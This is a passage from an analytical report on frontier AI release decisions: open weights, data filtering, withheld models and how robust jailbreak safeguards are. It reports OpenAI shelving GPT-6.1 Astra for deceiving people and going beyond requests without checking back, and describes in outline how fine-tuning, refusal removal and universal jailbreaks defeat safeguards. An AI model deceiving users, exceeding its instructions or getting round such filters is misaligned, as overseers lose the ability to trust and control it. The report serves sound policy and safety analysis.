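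It is also unclear whether filtering would work on the most capable models. The experimental models were weaker than other open models of their size, and a more capable model might work out a missing fact from the science that the filter left in. For gpt-oss, OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half, but the model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had made no such cut. This result is compatible with the experimental one, because halving the material on a subject is a much weaker measure than removing nearly all of it. Together, they suggest that a filter has to be very thorough to make any difference.

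Filtering is harder to apply to hacking than to biology because attackers and defenders need the same understanding of how software fails. Casper and colleagues list separating attack from defense as an unsolved problem. A model that never learned to find flaws cannot help anyone fix them. Filtering is therefore least promising for hacking, the ability that led Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict access to their strongest models in 2026.

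### Making safeguards resist modification

Developers can also leave the knowledge in the model and try to stop later training from bringing it out. In some methods, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights until the attack makes little progress. In another method, circuit breaking, the developer trains the model so that harmful subjects scramble its internal processing.

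These defences have done badly when outsiders test them. Casper and colleagues observed that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best defences last only several hundred training steps when another team attacks them. Inventors tend to train against a narrow range of attacks, so attackers can use others. Methods that last longer usually damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, circuit breaking wore off quickly even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A business adapting such a model to its own documents could remove the protection by accident.

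O'Brien and colleagues also combined circuit breaking with filtered data, and found that each made up for a weakness in the other.

| What the researchers did to the model | Filtered data | Circuit breaking | Both defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned it on relevant biology | Held for 10,000 steps | Failed early | Held for 10,000 steps |
| Put the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held | Held |
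| Fine-tuned it and put the answer in the prompt | Failed | Failed | Failed |

Even 10,000 steps takes little computing power. The longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues accepted that anyone able to run a short attack could also run a longer one. They thought good training material would be harder to get. The material they used, together with its test questions, had cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. But only one group has to pay for such material, because everyone else can get the altered weights for free if that group publishes them.

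Casper and colleagues also reviewed ways to give people only part of a model, such as keeping some of its layers on the developer's server, or to tie it to particular hardware. Users could not run such a model independently, so they would lose much of what makes open weights valuable. A simpler option is to host the model first, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights only if the results are reassuring.

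### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make it. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two tests for release: whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to the company's High capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harm before release.

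*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this. The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own training methods, they removed the model's refusals, then rewarded it for success at dangerous or closely related tasks. For biology, they trained it to search the web and gave it specialist material. For cybersecurity, they had it practise on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

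They compared the results with those of o3, a model OpenAI hosts and had rated below High, and of open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and trailed it on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

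In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. The altered model scored below o3 on the puzzles, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High even after this training. The company judged the added risk small and published the weights.

This is good evidence about gpt-oss, because few attackers in 2025 could have trained it better than OpenAI did. OpenAI also did not fine-tune the other open models for harm, so its comparison probably underestimated what they could do and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they had used fairly little training material and basic tools, and that restoring the biology data that had been filtered out might have made the model more dangerous.

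The result is of little use for judging stronger models, because gpt-oss passed by being too weak. In the hacking tests, it failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management, clumsy tool use and giving up too soon. Developers work hard to fix those faults. A model that is already at High or above before anyone alters it, such as GPT-6 Astra, fails the first test.

It also becomes harder to prove that a model is below a threshold, even when it might be. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic tested the model extensively in early 2026 but still could not confidently rule out that it would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's test assumed an attacker much less powerful than a state.

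The second test measures marginal risk, so it becomes easier to pass as other open models improve. Petropoulos and colleagues criticised it as a shifting standard that OpenAI applied without outside oversight. They added that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. Wallace and colleagues accepted that small increases in risk from successive releases could add up. They expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that safe release would then require new safeguards and a society better able to withstand attacks.

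### The case for open release

The AI Frontiers commentary argued that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if they have good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. It accepted that open models are easier to misuse, but objected to treating the developer's control as the main defence against catastrophe. Other defences are available, since banks can block suspicious payments, software companies can fix flaws, and firms that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous requests.

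It also said that openness makes AI more trustworthy. People who have the weights can look for hidden faults and backdoors before relying on a model, instead of accepting the developer's assurances. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier.

Local control matters for similar reasons. A hospital or law firm can adapt an open model to its own work without sending confidential records to the developer. It can also keep using a version it likes after the developer has moved to a newer one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a small model that runs on their phones without a signal.

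Supporters also want many companies to be able to provide AI. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan of the AI company Reflection wrote that three providers account for about 88% of US businesses' use of AI models through APIs. The AI Frontiers commentary warned of "digital feudalism," in which everyone has to rent essential technology from a handful of firms. It called for open models as capable as the best closed ones, and accepted that outside evaluation and a documented decision could be required before release.

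Many of these benefits do not depend on the strongest models. The Māori speech models and the cassava tool would remain legal and useful if developers kept only a few frontier models closed. But the worry about concentration would remain. If businesses come to need frontier ability to compete, they will still depend on the companies that have it, even if they can use a clearly worse open model.

A stronger reply is that requiring evidence before restriction is riskier for open weights than for hosted models. The provider of a hosted model can restrict it once the evidence arrives, but with open weights the evidence may come from an attack using a model that nobody can withdraw. Developers could learn from hosted models first and publish comparable weights later, but open models would then stay behind the frontier, which the commentary wanted to avoid.

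The facts have also changed since August 2025, when the commentary could say that even the best models gave malicious people only negligible advantages. By July 2026, an open-weight model, Kimi K3, could carry out a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI and CAISI found that it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. They concluded that, once it had initial access, it could attack small and poorly defended business networks without human help. The test network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

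The same results give some support to keeping only the strongest models closed. The best American models, tested with their safeguards off, reached step 28.5 on average. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, they managed to run their own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. Publishing a model like Kimi K3 therefore helps attackers substantially, but publishing the best closed models would have helped them much more.

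An open model's size also offers some protection. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it takes far more computing power than an ordinary criminal owns. Attackers can rent the hardware instead. The rental cost matters most if they want to run many attacks at once, and would hardly deter someone who needed only a few answers about a biological weapon.

The case for open weights is therefore strong for models that stay below dangerous capability thresholds even after serious attempts to train them past those thresholds, but weak for models already above them. A mistake with the more capable models could do the most harm, and releasing their weights would remove the developer's only means of correcting it.

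### Who still publishes their strongest weights

The most capable models available in late 2026 have closed weights. Mozilla reported that on 1 September the top four models on a widely used capability index were closed and the next four were open. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all keep the weights of their strongest models private.

Most companies that still release leading models as open weights are Chinese. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) listed the key open-weight releases up to October, and all four from 2026 came from Moonshot or Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) placed it about three months behind the closed frontier, and Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, about six months behind.

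OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models but keep their most capable ones closed. OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open language model in about five years, two days before the closed and more capable GPT-5. Google publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models but not those of Gemini. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models, but in July 2026 both it and Nvidia opposed blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Mozilla reported that the US government considered a ban that summer and decided against it.

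Meta was once the best-known advocate of open frontier models, but by August 2025 it had delayed its largest Llama model and suggested that it might keep its most capable future models closed, citing "novel safety concerns". In October 2026, Lambert still counted Meta among the developers of open-weight models, naming its newer Muse family as well as Llama, but his list of key releases includes nothing from Meta after Llama 3.1 in July 2024.

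Few companies publish the weights of models near the frontier, so a decision by one government could remove much of the supply. Forkast, a technology news site, reported that China's commerce ministry had consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to model weights.

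## Which models have been withheld, and for how long?

Since 2019, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each announced a model and declined to offer it to the public. This goes further than keeping a model's weights private, because developers that do that usually still sell access to anyone. The delays that have ended lasted between 13 days and nine months. Other restrictions are still in force, including one on the hacking skills of Anthropic's strongest models.

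### GPT-2

OpenAI set the precedent for withholding models on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, with about a twelfth of the parameters of the largest. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. Its evidence was mostly sample texts that were unusually fluent for the time, and it offered no measurement of how much harm the full model would add.

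OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and shared the largest with a few university research groups. On 5 November it published the largest too, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two Brown University graduates had trained and released their own copy, so the restriction had stopped working after about six months. The episode is of little use for judging the decisions of 2026, because nobody thought GPT-2 could break into a computer.

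### Claude Mythos Preview

Fortune (2026) revealed the existence of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, after a data leak. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Its stated reason was the model's skill at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something it should not, such as run an intruder's commands.

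The stated reasons for waiting were temporary. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expected AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier bug-finding tools had. They worried about the period before then, when attackers might learn to use the new models faster than software makers could repair old code. Anthropic gave defenders the model first to shorten that period.

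Their main evidence was a comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. When the researchers asked it to turn those flaws into exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already fixed the flaws, so the experiment measured the ability to exploit known flaws rather than find new ones.

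Another test covered about a thousand open-source projects and graded crashes from 1 (basic) to 5 (complete control of the program). Opus 4.6's best result was a single grade 3 crash. Mythos Preview reached grade 5 on ten programs, all with the latest fixes installed.

The model also found flaws that nobody had known about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an attacker crash any machine that answered an ordinary network connection. Anthropic found it during a thousand automated runs that cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other problems. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a way to take over a system remotely, and had a complete working exploit by morning. That result is the most relevant to misuse because it suggests that the model could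 supply the skill an attacker lacks.

Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for any of this. Carlini and colleagues attributed the hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If they are right, other companies' models will acquire it too as they improve at ordinary programming, whether or not their developers want it.

Anthropic gave access through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; and Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries. It promised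 up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Just Security reported that at least one unapproved group also got access, through one of Anthropic's vendors.

### The split into Fable and Mythos

Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. On 9 June, 63 days after announcing the Preview, it launched a newer model of the same class in the two versions described earlier, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted users. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to the Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. The public therefore got roughly the Preview's general ability, but without its hacking skills or most of its biology skills.

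Anthropic had first planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model. By June it judged them "robust enough for a general release", but admitted they were stricter than it would have liked and would block some harmless requests. Axios reported that the company wanted a more systematic way for vetted users to apply for Mythos 5 but had no clear timeline. The arrangement has lasted, apart from an interruption that summer when US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend both models.

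In November, Anthropic still offered its newest version, Mythos 5.2, only to vetted organisations. The original partners had gained access through a small programme organised by the company, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes verification programmes to which security teams and life scientists can apply.

The same page lists a score of 67.6% for Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks. Mythos Preview had scored 29.2% on that test. If the tasks were of similar difficulty, Anthropic now sells the public a model with far more underlying hacking ability than the one it withheld in April, and relies on safeguards to prevent people from using that ability.

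### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and said it would be "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). At first, only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google was withholding its most powerful model from the public for now.

According to Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, Google said it would widen access after more testing, starting with paying subscribers, and that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release. It gave no date for the wider release. A second post by Kavukcuoglu, on 13 October, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers, ending a delay of 13 days. Consumers still had to pay to use the model in Google's own chatbot, where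 it was reaching subscribers to two paid plans, according to Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*.

The evidence for withholding Argon was much weaker than Anthropic's had been. Google presented scores on coding and cybersecurity tests. According to the Reuters article *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026), a Google spokesperson said that on the most important tests, Argon was comparable to OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus, which were both already on sale.

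Some vetted access continued after the public release. Google was expanding its Fairwind Program for defenders to hundreds more partners, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026). The terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* include background checks on applicants, a ban on sharing or reselling access, and a rule that only an organisation's security staff may use the tools.

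### OpenAI's restricted and cancelled models

OpenAI has mostly handled hacking skills in the opposite order, selling a general model to the public and then giving vetted users a version with fewer limits. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public GPT-5.4. Arametis' *OpenAI Ships GPT-5.4-Cyber* (2026), a commentary on the launch, describes a model retrained to refuse defensive work less often. The model could also look for flaws in compiled software, the form in which most commercial programs are sold, without seeing the original code. A later model, GPT-6 Cyber, appears in Anthropic's comparison tables. Approved defenders get such models through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and in its cybersecurity plan OpenAI argues for making defensive tools widely available to trusted users (OpenAI).

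Measuring a delay makes little sense for these variants, because OpenAI built them for vetted users and had no plans to release them publicly later. OpenAI combined the two approaches in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra and held back only the most advanced cybersecurity uses.

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was also more persistent than its predecessor, which made it more useful and harder to keep within its instructions. People had expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI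 cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*.

The Associated Press called the decision a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. OpenAI later released a newer Astra in its place. Of the announced cases, this one comes closest to an unreleasable model. Vetting users would not have solved the problem, because the danger came from the model's own conduct.

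### The length of each delay

| Model or ability | Date withheld | What reached the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | 14 February 2019 | The same model, as open weights, on 5 November 2019 | 264 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, a comparable model with more safeguards, on 9 June 2026 | 63 days |
| Hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos models | 7 April 2026 | Nothing; vetted users only | Nearly eight months so far |
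| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April 2026 | The ordinary GPT-5.4 was already on sale | No public launch planned |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September 2026 | A later version | Never released |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | The same model, for paying users, on 13 October 2026 | 13 days |

These figures count from the day a company announced its decision, so they understate how much longer the developer's own staff had access than the public. Anthropic had been testing Mythos Preview for about a month before April. Google employees had been using Argon for weeks. The table also omits any model that a company withheld without announcing it.

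The length of the wait also depends on what the user needs the model to do. Someone who wanted Mythos Preview to write business software waited nine weeks, but a security researcher outside the approved organisations is still waiting for a version that will write exploits.

### What ended the delays

Anthropic says it released Fable 5 because its safeguards had improved, and the design of the release supports that explanation. The company used new classifiers to restrict access to the model's hacking skills and released its other capabilities, without declaring the hacking skills harmless.

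Repairs to vulnerable software cannot have been the main cause. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but Anthropic released Fable 5 without waiting for them to finish. In April, the owners of the affected programs had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Anthropic had found. Anthropic waits up to 135 days after reporting a flaw before publishing the details. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, that period ended on 20 August, ten weeks after Fable 5 went on sale.

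Money may have affected the timing. Fortune noted that Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after confidentially filing for a stock market listing, and a company about to sell shares has reason to put its best product on the market. Fable 5 cost customers less than half as much as Mythos Preview. This is all consistent with the explanation about safeguards, since better safeguards made it possible to sell the model. But the people who judged whether those safeguards were good enough worked for a company that stood to gain from the release.

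Competition is a more plausible explanation in Google's case. Reuters described Argon as an attempt to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI after months of delays, during which Google had abandoned a model its chief executive had promised for June. When Argon went on general sale, its introductory price was half the later one. Thirteen days was long enough to complete some tests and hear from early partners, but far too short for those partners to find and repair many weaknesses in the world's software. In *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, Schenck (2026) understood that access would widen once Google considered the model robust enough, so the official condition was probably more testing.

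OpenAI cited the lack of strong evidence of misuse when it released the full GPT-2 model, and by then an independent copy had made further waiting largely pointless. The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra ended when OpenAI replaced the model.

### Is "too dangerous to release" just marketing?

Calling a product too dangerous to sell is good publicity because it makes the product sound powerful and its maker sound responsible. Outsiders cannot test the claim if they cannot use the product. The software developer Simon Willison noted the publicity value on the day of Anthropic's announcement but concluded that the caution was probably justified (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*).

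Willison independently checked one of Anthropic's claims and found that OpenBSD's public list of corrections included a fix, dated 25 March, for the kind of crash Anthropic had described. The surrounding code was about 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, who said that AI-written bug reports had recently gone from mostly worthless to often very good. Those reports came from people using models already available, so they show that AI in general had become good at finding flaws. This makes Anthropic's account more believable, though it also makes Mythos less exceptional.

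Anthropic could not publish most of its evidence without helping attackers, so it published digital fingerprints of the unpublished documents. Outsiders can later use these to confirm that it had those findings in April and has not altered them. It also hired security professionals to check a sample of 198 reports, and they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also released a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model it was not selling.

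Independent testing confirmed much of this account. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. However, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own.

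*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is the most thorough check of the hype charge. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, mostly of exploit writing, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which sceptics had called just as good, was about three months ahead. Part of the confusion arose because early tests used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview. Several older tests were also too easy to distinguish the two models.

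Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws publicly recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for far more searching than usual, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The maintainers of curl had already scanned their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than those tools.

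So Anthropic's announcement probably overstated the model's advantage at finding flaws and was right about exploits. Anthropic also said that exploits had worried it most. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) named the model's skill at building complete attacks as a primary reason for the limited release. Epoch AI concluded that wide availability would probably force software makers to fix flaws much faster or suffer more successful attacks. This conclusion supports a period of restriction, but it doesn't establish whether nine weeks was too long or too short.

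A related suspicion is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve Mythos Preview to everyone and presented the shortage as a safety measure. Capacity was tight. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic included it in subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay for each use until capacity improved. The Preview's higher price, $25 per million input tokens against Fable 5's $10, may also mean that it cost more to run.

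A computing shortage could therefore have contributed to the decision in April, but it cannot explain what Anthropic did afterwards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model at the same price, but they differ in which subjects they will handle. A company that was only short of computers would limit usage or raise the price. It would have no reason to run background checks on people before letting them ask about software flaws.

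The marketing charge is harder to dismiss for Argon. Google announced the restriction together with favourable test scores, lifted it within two weeks, and said Argon was roughly level with models that anyone could buy. By contrast, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic held back a specific skill when it opened its model to the public. Google's delay looks more like an ordinary staged launch, with useful early testing by defenders. The charge is weakest for GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI gave up a planned release and saying that a model deceives people is poor advertising. But OpenAI did so a day before AI executives were due to meet the US president amid pressure over safety, so even this decision may have helped its reputation.

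### Why past delays are a poor guide to stronger models

The public record covers only a few delays, all of which the companies chose to announce. Every delay that has ended lasted nine months or less, so a sceptic could reasonably expect the next one to end too. But the record would not show a model that a developer decided was unsafe for any outsider and never announced.

The solutions that developers used may also stop working. Filtering by topic let Anthropic sell Fable 5, but it would not have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra from deceiving people, so OpenAI could only train a different version. That works only if the next version behaves better. If models tend to become both more persistent and more disobedient as they learn to work alone for longer, a developer could replace one version after another and find the same fault in each.

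## Can safeguards and vetting keep hosted access safe?

If developers could always make hosted access safe enough, no model would be too capable to release. Even if a company couldn't release the weights, it could sell supervised use to the public, or at least to people it had vetted. Under the worked risk model, keeping hosted access safe requires the failure rate of safeguards to fall as fast as the harm from each failure grows. Tests from 2025 and 2026 found that safeguards had improved greatly on the few subjects where developers have invested most. But the improvement has been uneven, and the most recent results suggest that capabilities have again outpaced safeguards.

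### The layers of protection

The first layer of protection is the developer's training of the model to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 94.7% of clearly harmful requests when it ran without other protection. On Anthropic's own chat site, where standing instructions add safety rules, the figure was 99.5%. Both figures are for single requests, and someone who keeps rewording a request has a better chance of getting a harmful response.

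Filters are separate programs that can block a response the model would otherwise give. For hacking, Anthropic uses two in sequence. A detector called a probe reads the model's internal activity in every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. Another AI model then examines the flagged conversations and helps decide which to block. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including the user's messages, files and search results.

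Filters need a rule about what to block, which is hard to write for a field where attackers and defenders do much of the same work. In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories it uses:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
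| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing fixes, investigating an attack | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic blocks much of the low-risk category as a safety margin, even though those requests are probably harmless. A user who finds a trick to get slightly past the filters can therefore usually get help only with routine work.

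The next layer sends blocked requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 for hacking and Claude Opus 5 for biology, and notifies the user of the change. On standard hacking tests, the filters triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8. Those tests measure skill, so they show what an ordinary user would get, not what someone trying to evade the filters could get.

Account monitoring is meant to catch patterns that no single request would reveal. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days to detect attacks spread across many requests. It also charges customers for some blocked requests, to disrupt coordinated attempts to defeat the filters.

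Monitoring works better when the provider knows who its users are, because a ban achieves little if the banned person can open another account. Identity checks on public services are still weak. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time.

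Vetted programmes rely much more on identity. The developer checks who applicants are and what they want to do, then relaxes the filters that would interfere with that work.

### One model at two tiers

Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, the same model with different safeguards, show how well these layers can separate two groups of users. The public loses very little outside the blocked subjects. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The difference is much larger for hacking. Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in an old version of Firefox, while someone who asked Fable 5.1 to do the same would normally get an answer from Opus 4.8.

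Anthropic can also relax some filters and keep others. Its programme for biologists is designed to remove the biology and chemistry filters but leave the cybersecurity filters on. Someone who stole a vaccine researcher's password could then misuse the model's biology skills, but the filters against hacking would still apply.

This arrangement gives the public most of the model's benefits at much lower risk. But Fable, the public version, still has all of Mythos's capabilities, so its safety depends on how hard the filters are to defeat.

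### How hard are the filters to defeat?

The most serious kind of failure is a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measures how long its experts take to find one. In December 2025 it reported a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. The head of the institute's red team gave the times as about ten minutes and seven hours in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025). The team, which simulates attacks on AI systems, had broken every system it tested.

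Protection was also narrow. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes to get help with other kinds of harm. According to AISI, developers had concentrated on biology, but joint testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had still revealed dozens of weaknesses there.

Results from 2026 are mostly better, though the testers used different tasks and standards:

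| System | Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, reported in May | AISI | About 6 hours | Got hacking advice |
| Claude Fable 5, June | Paid public bug hunt | Over 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5, June | AISI | A brief first test | Progress towards a universal jailbreak |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours | No universal jailbreak, and no working exploit from Fable alone |
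| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |

The Star reported the ChatGPT result in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and Anthropic published the others. In four of Trajectory Labs' sessions, the testers ended up with an exploit, but a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help.

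A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak is impressive, but a small team might still find one quickly. If discoveries come at random and at a constant rate, the result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one about every 330 hours. A team of five could put in that much work in under two weeks. The calculation also assumes that criminals are no more skilled than the bug hunt's participants, and AISI's early progress suggests that skill matters a great deal.

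Attack methods are also improving. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool needs fewer hours of expert work, so a safeguard can weaken even if the developer changes nothing.

Tests that cover a wider range of harms are less reassuring. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, used automated attacks to pursue 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories, from fraud to child safety. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges from different companies judged the response harmful. 5.76% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. The attacks on Fable 5.1 used a newer attacking model, which may explain part of the increase.

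These figures are compatible with the strong results from the bug hunt. Both Fable models almost always resisted requests for exploits and ransomware, which their cybersecurity filters cover. Many of the other categories probably depend more on the model's own refusals, which Anthropic also found to be weaker in Fable 5.1. Without other protection, Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.9% of clearly harmful requests, about two percentage points more than Fable 5.1.

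People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, which Anthropic denied, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported. In response to these disputes, Anthropic proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they could not get elsewhere, works on many tasks, takes little effort to use and is easy to find. It scores 0 if it adds nothing to existing tools. For example, tricking a model into finding the Log4Shell flaw would score 0 now, because every scanner detects it, but would count as serious if no other tool could find it.

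The scale makes it easier to decide which failures to fix first. But its ratings are based on marginal risk, so a jailbreak's rating falls as other companies' models improve. A developer that rates its own product's failures also has an incentive to rate them low.

### Has robustness kept pace with capability?

Robustness grew much faster than it had to in some periods and stalled in others. In 2025, AISI measured a 40-fold gain within six months, and the bug hunt on Fable 5 suggests further progress by June 2026. Over that period, safeguards against a few kinds of misuse may well have improved faster than the models' ability to do harm, but nobody has measured that ability on a scale that would show whether they did.

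Fable 5.1 is more capable than Fable 5, but its safeguards are no more robust, so the expected harm is higher. With safeguards off, the success rate on the Firefox test rose from 88.4% for Fable 5 to 98.0% for Fable 5.1. On another test, Fable 5.1 took full control of 17 programs, compared with 13 for Fable 5. In Anthropic's own test with an automated attacker, the filters on Fable 5.1 were "comparably robust" to those on Fable 5.

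The change was modest, and Anthropic still placed the model in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk because it had seen no new kinds of attack. But capability has kept growing, with the scores of Anthropic's vetted models on CyScenarioBench, the test of complete simulated attacks, rising from 61.7% in September to 76.3% in November. The filters would have had to improve considerably in the same two months to keep expected harm from rising.

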